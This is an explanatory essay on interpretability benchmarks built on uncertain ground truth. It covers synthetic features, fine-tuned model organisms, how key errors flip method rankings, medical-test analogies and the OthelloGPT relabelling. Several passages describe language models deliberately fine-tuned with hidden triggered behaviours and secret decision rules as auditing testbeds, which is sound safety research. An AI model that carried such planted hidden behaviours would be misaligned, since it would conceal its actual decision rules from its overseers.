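# Interpretability benchmarks built on wrong or uncertain ground truth: how they mislead, how to detect it, and how to reduce the damage

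## Models with known contents, and where the answer key comes from

Interpretability research studies what a neural network represents internally and how it arrives at its outputs. Its methods produce claims, for example that a network keeps track of who is speaking in a dialogue, or that it judged an X-ray by a mark in the corner of the film. These claims are hard to check because nobody has an independent record of what an ordinary trained network contains. In their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) describe a chicken-and-egg problem: if a true explanation of a model already existed, nobody would need a method for finding one.

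Much early work used human expectations as the answer key. One common test, which the textbook criticises, counted a method as successful if the region it highlighted overlapped well enough with the box a person had drawn around the object. But a network may recognise cars by the highway behind them, in which case a method that correctly highlights the highway scores lower than one that wrongly highlights the car.

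The alternative is to test methods on a model organism, which is a model or a set of synthetic activations that researchers build with known contents. The benchmark scores a method's output against an answer key, which is the list of features, the algorithm or the behaviour that the method should find. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) make the case for doing this with circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular function. A procedure for checking circuits deserves trust only if it separates true circuits from false ones, and nobody knows the true circuits in the models people care about. Testing on a model organism works only if the answer key is right, and how sure a builder can be of that depends on where the key came from.

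### Activations, features and the methods that read them

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines an image model that turns each small patch of a picture into 768 numbers.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this patch is striped". Researchers often assume the linear representation hypothesis, that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If each activation has only two numbers, "striped" might be the direction (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (3, 4) then has 5 units of stripe, since 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and an activation of (4, −3) has none. A network can hold more features than there are numbers in an activation if the features' directions are not quite perpendicular, which researchers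 call superposition.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one given property from a network's activations. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) describes a closely related method for the concept of stripes. The method runs pictures with and without stripes through the network, collects the activations from one layer, and uses them to learn a vector that represents the concept. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

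A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled examples. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and each unit of that dictionary is a latent. The SAE in the aircraft study turns 768 numbers into 8,192 latents:

z = ReLU(W·x + b)

where x is the activation, W and b are learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training penalises two things, the error in rebuilding x from z and the average size of the entries of z, so that most latents stay at or near zero for any one patch. A researcher then looks at which patches switch a latent on and guesses at its meaning; one latent might respond to propellers. The guess can be sensible and still miss. As Gupta and colleagues point out, latents can be easy for people to interpret and can rebuild the activations well without being the variables the network computes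 with.

An explainer works on inputs and outputs instead. It scores how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. In the notation of Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, many explainers estimate the importance of a part S of the input x as

e = f(x) − f(x without S)

where f is the model's output. Suppose a network scores a picture 0.9 for "bird", and 0.3 once someone has removed the wings. The wings then get an importance of 0.6.

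### Model organisms in biology and in AI

The term "model organism" comes from the life sciences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), it came into wide use with the genome projects of the 1990s, and in 2000 the US National Institutes of Health designated an official set that included the mouse, the rat, the fruit fly, the zebrafish and budding yeast. These are evolved animals, plants and microbes that laboratories have standardised. One common reason for applying a result from mice to humans is their shared ancestry.

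The meaning of "model organism" has shifted in AI safety. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post from researchers at Anthropic, proposed building "in vitro demonstrations" of dangerous failures, partly to test which techniques catch a failure known to be present. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for language models deliberately trained to show a particular behaviour, as a simplified stand-in for undesired behaviours that arise on their own.

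Biologists start with an organism and study what is in it, whereas AI researchers start with a trait and make something that has it. The AI approach is closer to psychiatric research, where, according to the encyclopedia, researchers select animal models more for showing the symptoms of a disorder than for sharing its cause. A language model trained to flatter its users has the symptom, but the cause may differ from that of flattery in an ordinary chat model. A fine-tuned model organism at least shares a base model with ordinary chat models, while synthetic activations aren't derived from any model.

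### Four sources of an answer key

The most complete key comes from leaving out the network. The builder picks directions at random and adds a few of them together to make each artificial activation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) the dictionary holds 3,200 directions in a space of 100 numbers, and each activation is a sum

x = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₃₂₀₀f₃₂₀₀

in which about 20 of the coefficients c differ from zero. Someone then trains an SAE on the sums and compares its latents with the planted directions f. This is harder than it sounds. So many directions cannot all stand at right angles in 100 dimensions. If the active coefficients all equal 1, a sum of 20 random directions typically projects by about √(20/100) ≈ 0.45 onto a planted direction that is not in the sum, nearly half of what a feature that is present contributes.

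Here the builder knows every direction and every coefficient in every sample. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that the true quality of an SAE can be computed only in this setting. The builder assumes that real networks also store information as sparse sums of directions, with roughly these statistics. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), who plant correlated, hierarchical features in *SynthSAEBench*, acknowledge that the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction in their data, so an SAE design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a language model. Succeeding on this data is easier than succeeding on a language model, so it doesn't show that a design will work on one. No downstream network uses these activations, so nobody can remove a feature and watch an output change.

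A builder can fix a real computation in a network's weights. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into a working transformer, the type of network behind language models, so the builder knows the algorithm and which component carries out each step. Using such a network as a benchmark assumes that methods behave on it as they do on a trained one. There is reason to doubt this, since Gupta and colleagues found that most weights and activations in compiled transformers are zero and that none of their features are in superposition. Their own benchmark trains networks to follow a prescribed circuit. The resulting weights are more natural, but the guarantee is weaker, because the training pushes components outside the circuit to have no varying effect on the output only for inputs of the kind the task supplies.

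Far more often, builders control only the data. They write a rule that generates inputs and labels, train a network in the ordinary way, and take the answer key from the rule. *IMEX Interaction-Based Model Explanation* (2026), for example, uses a table of ones and zeros that marks which columns of a synthetic dataset are connected to the target under the generating rules. The table is made without using the trained model. OthelloGPT, a network trained on move lists from the board game Othello, is another example, because the moves determine the board position at each step.

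In these cases, the builder knows the rule and can measure the network's accuracy. The builder then infers from the accuracy that the network follows the rule using the same variables, but this inference is often weak. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), researchers trained image networks on data in which two features, such as shape and colour, each predicted the label perfectly. One feature was always much easier to read from the activations than the other. Colour was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier to read than texture. In some layers, the feature that was harder to read was even harder to read than in an untrained network.

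Careful dataset design can strengthen the inference that a network relies on a planted feature. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) gives the example of a watermark added to X-ray images. A network might ignore a watermark that always matches the label, because the medical signs also predict the label. The remedy is to reassign the labels so that the medical signs no longer predict them. A network that still scores well on new images must then be relying on the watermark.

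The last source is fine-tuning, further training of a finished language model on a narrow set of examples. The builder plants a behaviour with a trigger and a reaction. Szablewski and colleagues planted three: belief in eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and mentions of submarines in military contexts. AuditBench is a larger collection built the same way.

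The builder of such a model knows the training data, the base model, and the results of any behavioural tests they have run. The main test measures the expression rate, the share of responses to trigger prompts in which the planted behaviour appears. The builder also needs to test prompts without the trigger, because a model may have learned to produce the behaviour all the time, as Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) observe in *How to train your model organism*. Szablewski and colleagues ran this second test, and their directly trained models showed the behaviour in 0.14% of responses on average and 1.0% at most.

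The builder can only assume what is inside the model. A model that brings up submarines in military contexts may have learned only that habit, or it may have learned to bring up naval equipment in general, a broader habit that the test prompts never exposed. The builder also can't infer from a high expression rate what else the fine-tuning changed.

### Ground truth of the data and ground truth of the model

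Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish two kinds of ground truth. The ground truth of the data is the rule or variables that generated the inputs and labels. The ground truth of the model is the set of features and computations the trained model uses, including any its makers did not intend. Interpretability methods are meant to describe the model, so an answer key taken from the data is correct only where the two match.

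They differed in an experiment from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). The researchers took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each one. The noise level p was the probability that a caption disagreed with its picture. They trained networks at different values of p and then tested them on pictures without captions. Accuracy on that test should be low for a network that had relied on the caption and high for one that had relied on the picture.

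At p = 0 the caption is always correct, and it is a simple cue. Mucsányi and colleagues, who retell the experiment in their textbook, therefore expect a good explainer to place all the importance on the caption. They judge that the explainer SmoothGrad did best by that standard, but note that nobody had quantified this. Yet the 2017 paper reports that the network used the picture more than the caption for cabs at every noise level, and that for cucumbers it sometimes used one and sometimes the other. So on the cab pictures, the explainer that does best by the textbook's answer key is the one that places the most importance on the cue the network used less.

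I would not rely heavily on this case, since the paper itself calls its ground truth approximate. High accuracy without captions shows that the picture was enough, but the caption may still have had some influence when it was present. Still, the textbook judges explainers by what people expect a model to look at, a few pages after warning against doing so, which suggests the mistake is easy to make even for people who are watching for it.

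### How a key can be wrong

An answer key can list something the model doesn't contain. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) gives an example from graph networks, which classify diagrams of nodes and links. The builder plants a small pattern, motif A, in every graph of one class and motif B in every graph of the other. The network can get every answer right by looking for B and answering "class A" whenever B is missing. It then never uses motif A, but the key still lists it, so the benchmark wrongly records an error when an explainer doesn't find it.

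The opposite fault is omission, where M contains an item that K lacks. Fine-tuned language models are especially prone to it, because the key lists one behaviour and the training may have changed much more. Wang and colleagues examined a released set of models trained to apply a hidden rule to decisions, such as whether to buy a car, and to answer only "yes" or "no". When asked to explain a decision, one of these models gave no reasons. An investigator who reported that the model had lost the ability to explain itself would be describing a real change, but would get no credit under a key that contained only the car-buying rule.

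Sometimes several answer keys fit everything the benchmark's builder knows. A popular test for graph explainers plants a "house", a square with a triangle on top, and lists the whole house as the answer. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square alone or the triangle alone predicts the label nearly as well. An explainer that returns only the triangle may have correctly identified what the network uses, but it still loses marks for omitting the square. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) describes a related problem, which Faber and colleagues call "redundant evidence": when several explanations are valid, comparing a method's output with only one of them makes the method look worse than it is. Experiments on the network can sometimes settle which key is right. If two descriptions predict the same result for every experiment anyone can run, the builder has no good reason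 to prefer either.

### A right key on an unrepresentative organism

A model organism may also be unlike the models people want to understand, even if its answer key is accurate. Compiled transformers are the obvious example, because their answer keys are as accurate as possible but their weights look like nothing that training produces.

With language models the difference is harder to see from outside. Szablewski and colleagues trained each behaviour into models by seven methods and adjusted the training so that the models expressed it at roughly the same rate. "Prefers Italian food" described every model in its family equally well. Yet the success of the interpretability methods varied widely with the training method, and it was generally far lower on models that had learned the behaviour by imitating another model organism's outputs. Wang and colleagues point out that most work of this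 kind relies on the assumption that model organisms resemble deployed models closely enough for the findings to carry over. When they retrained 80 of the car-buying models by a different method, with the same hidden rules, the models' general conversation and the naturalness of their written reasoning both moved back towards the base model's. Of the tools tested, the logit lens, which translates activations into words, had the success rate that followed these changes most clearly. It tended to recover the hidden rule better in the models whose general abilities had improved most.

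## How a wrong answer key changes which method wins

Errors in an answer key can put a worse method ahead of a better one. They would do little harm to a comparison if they lowered every method's score in the same proportion, because the order would stay the same. A small invented benchmark shows how the order can change.

Suppose a builder draws up 100 candidate features for a model organism, and the model contains 20 of them. The answer key also lists 20, but only 14 of those are in the model. The other 6 entries are false, and the key omits 6 features that the model does contain. Methods A and B each report 20 features:

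| Candidate features | Number | Reported by A | Reported by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model and in the key | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| In the model, missing from the key | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| In the key, not in the model | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| In neither | 74 | 2 | 1 |

A common score for such lists is F1, which combines precision (the share of reported features that are correct) with recall (the share of correct features that the method reports):

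F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

18 of A's 20 features are correct when checked against the model itself, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.90. B has 13 correct and an F1 of 0.65. But A matches 12 entries in the key, which lowers its F1 to 0.60, while B matches 19, which raises its F1 to 0.95. A loses credit for six real features that the builder didn't know about, and B gains credit for six that don't exist.

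The key is right about 88 of the 100 candidates, but that overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it can correctly rank a method at 0.90 above one at 0.65. Both methods report 20 features, so any candidate that both report, or that neither reports, adds the same amount to both scores. The ranking therefore depends entirely on the disputed items, which only one method reports. There are between 14 and 18 of these, depending on how far the two lists overlap, and the key is wrong about 12 of them. A builder with limited time should recheck the disputed items first.

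### When errors in the key leave the ranking alone

Some keys with just as many errors would have ranked A and B correctly. To see which, it helps to use a different score, Youden's J, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate:

J = t − f

Here t is the share of the model's features that the method reports, and f is the share of absent features that it reports. For A, t = 18/20 = 0.90 and f = 2/80 = 0.025, so J = 0.875. For B, t = 13/20 = 0.65 and f = 7/80 = 0.0875, so J = 0.5625.

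Let p be the share of listed features that are really in the model, and q the share of unlisted features that are also in the model. In the example, p = 14/20 = 0.7 and q = 6/80 = 0.075.

Now assume that the key's errors are independent of the method's, given what is in the model. This means that the method is as likely to report a real feature that the key omits as one that the key lists. It is also as likely to report a false entry as any other absent feature. A listed feature is then real with probability p, in which case the method reports it at rate t, and absent with probability 1 − p, in which case the method reports it at rate f. The same reasoning applies to unlisted features, with q in place of p:

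measured true-positive rate = p·t + (1 − p)·f

measured false-positive rate = q·t + (1 − q)·f

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

measured J = (p − q)·(t − f) = (p − q) × true J

Every method's J shrinks by the same factor. The order of the methods stays the same on average as long as a listed feature is more likely to be real than an unlisted one (p > q). In the example, p − q = 0.625, so if the errors were independent, A's J would be 0.547 and B's would be 0.352.

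Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved an equivalent result for classifiers. The balanced error is the average of the false-positive and false-negative rates, which equals (1 − J)/2. A classifier that minimises the balanced error on corrupted labels also minimises it on clean ones, and finding it doesn't require knowing how many labels are wrong.

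Independent errors still shrink the gap between A and B from about 0.31 to about 0.20, so chance variation can more easily reverse their ranking. A benchmark with this key needs roughly 1/0.625² ≈ 2.6 times as many items to separate two methods as reliably as one with a perfect key.

Against the actual key, A's measured J is 12/20 − 8/80 = 0.50, close to the 0.547 expected if its errors were independent of the key's. B's is 19/20 − 1/80 = 0.94, far above the expected 0.352. The ranking reversed because B shares the key's mistakes. It reported none of the six features the key omits and all six of the key's false entries. If its errors had been independent of the key's, it would have reported about four of the omitted features and probably none or one of the false entries.

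A wrong answer key can easily favor a method that rests on the same assumption as the key. For example, an explainer for graph networks that is designed to return complete shapes would match a key that marks the whole "house", even if the network used only the triangle.

### Recall and F1 lack this protection

Many benchmarks report recall alone, because a builder who planted a few features mainly wants to know whether a method finds them. Recall can reverse a ranking even when the errors are independent. Keep p at 0.7, and compare two new methods. Method C has a sensitivity (another name for the true-positive rate) of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, meaning that it correctly leaves out 99% of absent features. Method D has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of only 0.60. Their measured recalls are

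C: 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.633

D: 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.715

D scores higher even though C finds more of the real features. D reports 40% of absent features, so it reports 40% of the key's false entries, which the benchmark counts as successes. On the 100-feature benchmark, D would report about 49 features and C about 19. C still ranks first on J, at 0.556 against 0.281 for D.

F1 penalises long lists, but it can fail in the same way. Suppose method E reports ten of the 20 real features and nothing else, while method F reports all 20 along with 21 absent ones. E has a slightly higher true F1 score, 0.667 against 0.656. If the errors are independent, E matches about 7 of the key's entries and scores 0.467 against the key, while F matches the 14 real entries and, on average, 1.6 of the false ones, and scores 0.511.

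Menon and colleagues show that these failures are hard to avoid. Among weighted sums of the two error rates, only the balanced error and its multiples keep a straight-line relationship to their true values under every pattern of independent corruption. The area under the ROC curve also keeps this relationship. It is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen real feature above a randomly chosen absent one, so a benchmark can use it when methods output scores instead of lists.

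J isn't always the right score. It ranks F above E with both the perfect key and the faulty one, but someone who has to check every reported feature by hand might well prefer E. The problem grows with the number of absent candidates. If there are 10,000 candidates and 20 are real, a method that reports all 20 along with 100 false ones has a J of 0.99, although five-sixths of its list is wrong. Independent errors in the key don't change how J ranks methods, but a benchmark builder who cares about false reports still needs precision, which depends on the key being right.

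### Imperfect reference standards in medical testing

Medical researchers have long had to evaluate tests without a perfect answer key. They compare a new test with a reference standard, such as examining a tissue sample under a microscope, which is sometimes wrong too. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, explains that a test commonly looks worse than it is when its errors are independent of the reference standard's, but can look better than it is when the errors are strongly correlated.

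In one of his simulations, a classifier no better than a coin toss is scored against a reference that is wrong in 30% of cases, always on cases where the classifier is wrong too. With 500 positive and 500 negative cases, the classifier makes 500 errors. The reference shares 300 of them, so only 200 count. The classifier's apparent sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8, and its J rises from 0 to 0.6.

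An imperfect reference distorts a comparison more when only one of the two tests shares its errors. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, simulated two tests scored against the same imperfect reference. The estimated differences in sensitivity and specificity were strongly biased only when one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference's and the other test's did not. A and B differ in this way. Comparisons using odds ratios were biased even when the errors were uncorrelated, so the choice of score matters here too.

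They also compared two real tests for visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease. Treating microscopy as perfect gave specificity estimates of 76–79% for the first test and 80–82% for the second. Allowing for the cases microscopy missed raised the estimates to 90–91% and 93–94%. Both tests had looked much worse than they probably were, but the second had the higher specificity either way. Independent errors should produce this result, but it is weak evidence that the errors were independent, because the basic form of the statistical model assumes they are.

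A reference can also have omissions but no false entries. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which the reference detects half of the patients and never raises a false alarm. A new test that detects 80% of patients has a measured sensitivity of 80% if its errors are independent of the reference's, but 96% if the two tests tend to detect the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4. The answer key for a fine-tuned language model often has omissions but no false entries, and measured recall is then accurate as long as the method's errors are independent of the key's. But if the key mostly lists features that are easy to find, a method that finds only easy features will seem to find nearly everything.

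In dentistry, the reference and the AI system can share errors because both rely on the same image. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation at the tips of tooth roots. In 33 of them, the reference was a person's reading of the same image that the system received. Such images miss many cases; in a study of human cadavers, a single digital X-ray revealed only 27% of those confirmed by tissue samples.

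One commercial system detected 92.3% of cases when the reference was a reading of the same X-rays, but 47.9% when the reference was a three-dimensional scan read by specialists who had not seen the system's results. These figures come from different studies with different patients, so the reference may not explain the whole gap.

Alkhattab and Bokhary also work out what would follow if a system did no more than reproduce its human readers. They assume that the system agrees with 90% of the readers' positive findings, that the readers detect 27% of true cases, and that the system flags 2% of the cases they miss. Its sensitivity to the disease would then be

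0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73 ≈ 0.26

They present this as a scenario rather than a correction, since a real system might use signs in the image that people overlook. They also note that hiding the system's output from the readers would not solve the problem, because neither the readers nor the system can see a lesion that the image doesn't show. The reference has to draw on information that the system did not have. A probe trained on a builder's labels and scored against the same kind of labels has the same weakness.

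If the errors are independent, the scores can be corrected. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two correction methods that medical researchers use when they know the reference's sensitivity and specificity. In the 100-feature example, a builder who knew p and q could divide each measured J by 0.625. A's corrected J would be 0.80, reasonably close to its true value of 0.875, but B's would be 1.5, which is impossible because J can't exceed 1. An impossible value suggests that the method and the key share errors, but a plausible value doesn't rule this out.

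### Wrong labels in image benchmarks

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets from mainstream machine learning. They used a trained classifier's predictions to flag doubtful labels, and five people checked each flagged example. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and about 6% in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. When experts also reviewed a sample of unflagged ImageNet pictures, they found many more problems, which raised the ImageNet estimate to nearly 20%.

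When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the label errors they had identified in ImageNet, the overall ranking of 34 image models barely changed, but the corrections affected only a small share of the pictures. When they scored the models only on pictures whose original label was wrong and whose correct label was clear, the ranking nearly reversed. With the corrected labels, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a much smaller one, rose from last to first. The models that did best by the original labels had partly learned to reproduce the labellers' mistakes.

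The effect on a whole benchmark depends on how common the mislabeled items are. On the corrected labels, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if mislabeled pictures made up 9% of the ImageNet test set instead of 2.9%. Interpretability benchmarks may be more vulnerable than ImageNet because their answer keys are often short. One false entry in a 20-entry key makes 5% of the key wrong.

### Repeated selection on one key

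Northcutt and colleagues suggest two reasons why the larger models reproduced the labelling mistakes. Smaller models may be less able to learn the patterns in the errors. Or researchers may have favoured designs that fit the mistakes, by spending years choosing designs for their accuracy on the original labels. The study did not test which explanation is right, but the second could apply to any benchmark a field uses repeatedly.

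*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of the standard scores in SAE research, says that later work builds on whichever variant won the last comparison. Small improvements add up if the benchmark ranks variants correctly. Otherwise, researchers build on changes that only look better, and real improvements go unnoticed.

The damage can accumulate when a team tunes a method against a wrong key. In the 100-feature example, suppose a team starts with method A and keeps any change that raises its F1 against the key. Replacing one of the six omitted features in A's list with one of the key's false entries raises the measured score from 0.60 to 0.65 and lowers the true score from 0.90 to 0.85. After six such replacements, the measured score is 0.90 and the true score is 0.60. If the team then fixes A's two remaining real errors, A matches the key exactly and its measured score reaches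 1.00, but its true score is 0.70, down from 0.90 at the start.

Moving towards a flawed key can still help a weak method. If the method's true F1 is 0.30, it will probably improve, because most of the key is right. The danger increases as methods improve, because a method that is already more accurate than the key can reach a perfect score only by getting worse.

Selection can also create shared errors where none existed. Suppose a team trains many variants of a method, each with an 80% chance of finding any given real feature, independently of the key. By luck, about one variant in ten will miss at least three of the six features that the key omits. The benchmark penalises variants for finding these features but not for missing them, so the lucky variants are more likely to win. If the next round of work starts from them, it may inherit whatever made them miss those features. The independence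 that protected the ranking by J no longer holds for the winners.

A stronger form of selection is to search directly for the output that scores best. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) point out that for any explainer, someone can construct a score that ranks it first, for instance by measuring how close each explanation is to that explainer's own output. They also raise Goodhart's law, the concern that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. They tested this on a network that judges whether film reviews are positive, by searching for the explanations that did best on two standard scores. One of these, comprehensiveness, measures how much the prediction changes as words are removed in order of their claimed importance. The search reached 0.740 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.682 for the best existing explainer they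 tested.

The searched explanations also did well on average on several other scores and were competitive in tests with known answers, so optimising for comprehensiveness did little visible damage here, despite Goodhart's law. One likely reason is that comprehensiveness is computed from the network's own predictions, without an answer key. Optimising for it can exploit quirks of the network, but it can't make a method reproduce a builder's false beliefs about what the network contains.

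## The model encodes the feature in a different form

An answer key can include the right property but in a form the network doesn't use. For OthelloGPT, changing the labels but not the network made a failing method nearly perfect.

### OthelloGPT and the colour of a disc

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs, black on one side and white on the other, on an 8×8 board. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs flip to the player's colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of such moves. The lists named only the squares, not the board, colours or rules. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the network's first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this,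 because a second network, trained on no games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, did badly. Their error rate never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on a network with random weights. Probes with an extra layer, which can compute nonlinear functions of the activations, reduced the error to 1.7%, but on the random network they did little better than the linear probes. The natural conclusion was that the trained network stored the board in a nonlinear form.

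A causal test also seemed to support that conclusion. The researchers adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe decoded a board with one disc flipped. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, was wary of such powerful techniques and looked at individual neurons instead. Some fired on every other move. One responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the same squares with the colours reversed on even-numbered moves. A linear probe trained only on odd moves, or only on even ones, was almost perfect on those moves, and it worked reasonably well on the other half once he reversed its predictions. The activations encoded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, whereas the original labels recorded its colour.

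The rules of Othello make ownership the more natural label. OthelloGPT predicts moves for both players, and swapping the colour of every disc along with the player to move leaves the legal moves the same. A network that stores ownership can therefore use one set of computations for both players.

Some simple algebra shows why the linear probes failed. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let s be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour is then m × s, with +1 for black. A linear probe that can read both m and s computes

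a·m + b·s + k

and has to return a positive number for black discs and a negative one for white. The two ways for a disc to be black require a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0, which together mean that k is positive. The two ways for it to be white require a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0, which mean that k is negative. No choice of weights satisfies all four. A nonlinear probe can combine m and s, and Nanda's guess is that the original one did.

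*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) compared the two sets of labels layer by layer. The linear results below come from that paper, and the nonlinear results come from Li and colleagues, who used a separate network of the same design. Each figure is the percentage of squares classified correctly.

| Layer | Linear probe, black/white/empty | Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | Linear probe, mine/yours/empty |
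|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 88.7 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 92.5 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 75.7 | 95.2 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 75.7 | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 75.6 | 97.6 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 75.4 | 98.2 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 74.9 | 95.4 | 99.5 |

The linear probes trained on black-and-white labels apparently learned which squares were empty and next to nothing about colour, so their results probably aren't the partial success they appear to be. About 53% of squares are empty in Li and colleagues' data. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right on 0.53 + 0.47/2 ≈ 76% of squares, slightly more than any figure in the black-and-white column.

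### Which methods the first key would have favoured

A benchmark built on the black-and-white key would have ranked nonlinear probes above linear ones, and it could also have misranked SAE latents. Suppose a square is empty half the time, black a quarter of the time and white a quarter of the time, and that either player is equally likely to be the one to move. One latent fires exactly when the square holds a disc of the player to move, which is how the network encodes it. Against the label "black", half of its firings are correct and it fires on half of the black discs, so its F1 is 0.50. A cruder latent fires whenever the square is occupied. Half of its firings are also correct, but it fires on every black disc, so its F1 is 0.67. With ownership labels, the first latent scores 1.00 and the second still scores 0.67.

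Probe accuracy alone can't show whether the new labels did better only because they suit linear probes, which would make the new key as biased as the old one, this time towards linear methods. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, also tested the new directions by editing with them. They flipped a disc by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, then counted how many of the network's predicted moves were wrong for the altered board. The average was 2.72 errors without an edit, 0.12 with the original step-by-step method and 0.10 with the single vector. For erasing a disc, the single vector left 0.02 errors and the original method left 0.11. Hazineh and colleagues found further evidence in the network's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier moves to later ones.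 Almost all the heads in the third and fourth layers attended to the moves of one player only.

The black-and-white key had passed its own causal test, though, and edits based on it worked almost as well. A successful edit shows that a probe has found something the network uses, but not that the network uses the probe's labels, because an edit made through a nonlinear probe may work by changing simpler features underneath. By Nanda's account, the researcher Chris Olah had predicted this before the relabelling, in a discussion with Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper and expected the representation to be truly nonlinear.

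The new key also has limits. When Hazineh and colleagues edited the board representation at a single layer, the edits worked mostly in the middle layers and had no visible effect in the last two, where the probes were most accurate. In a one-layer network, they could read the board linearly, but editing it didn't change the predicted moves as expected. A benchmark that takes its activations from the last layer would therefore test methods on features that the network has already finished using.

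### Chess and Othello benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

SAE researchers have also used board games as test cases. According to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, researchers had previously searched OthelloGPT for single latents that identified one state of one square with both high precision and high recall. They found such latents for only 33 of the 192 combinations of square and state.

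In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark from OthelloGPT and a chess network of the same design, trained on 16 million human games. In both networks, interpretable latents usually described the board from the point of view of the player to move. For example, a latent would mean "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". Nanda reports that Haoxing Du had noticed the same thing in networks that play Go.

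Karvonen and colleagues dealt with this by taking activations only from the point just before White's move, when "white" and "mine" refer to the same pieces. An answer key that labels pieces by colour is therefore correct. However, the benchmark can no longer distinguish a latent for "white" from a latent for "mine", since both get the same score.

They scored SAEs on coverage and board reconstruction. Coverage takes each property on a list, such as "there is a knight on f3", finds the single latent with the best F1 for it, and averages these scores. Board reconstruction can use several latents for each property. A latent counts as a detector for a property if the property is present at least 95% of the time when the latent fires, and board reconstruction marks the property as present whenever any of its detectors fires. Coverage can therefore give a low score to a latent that represents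 a combination of pieces. If a latent fires only when there is a knight on f3 and a pawn on e4, and this covers 30% of the boards with a knight on f3, its F1 for the knight is 0.46 even though it is never wrong when it fires. With board reconstruction, a few such latents together could still detect the knight on every board where it is present.

The best SAE scores were 0.52 for coverage and 0.95 for reconstruction on Othello, and 0.48 and 0.85 on chess. How good an SAE looks therefore depends heavily on whether the key requires one latent per property. Linear probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on everything, but they were trained on the key's labels, while the SAEs had to divide up the board without any labels. Karvonen and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that SAEs miss some of the information in the activations. They also acknowledge that their scores are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions.

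One such preconception is that the board position is all there is to find. Nanda and colleagues found that OthelloGPT also encodes which discs the latest move flipped. Editing the direction that represents "flipped" changed the predicted moves, and the average number of errors on the altered boards fell from 1.69 to 0.49. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) showed that linear probes on the same network can separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three ways of breaking the rules. A latent for "just flipped" would be a real discovery, but an answer key that lists only squares and colours gives no direct credit for it.

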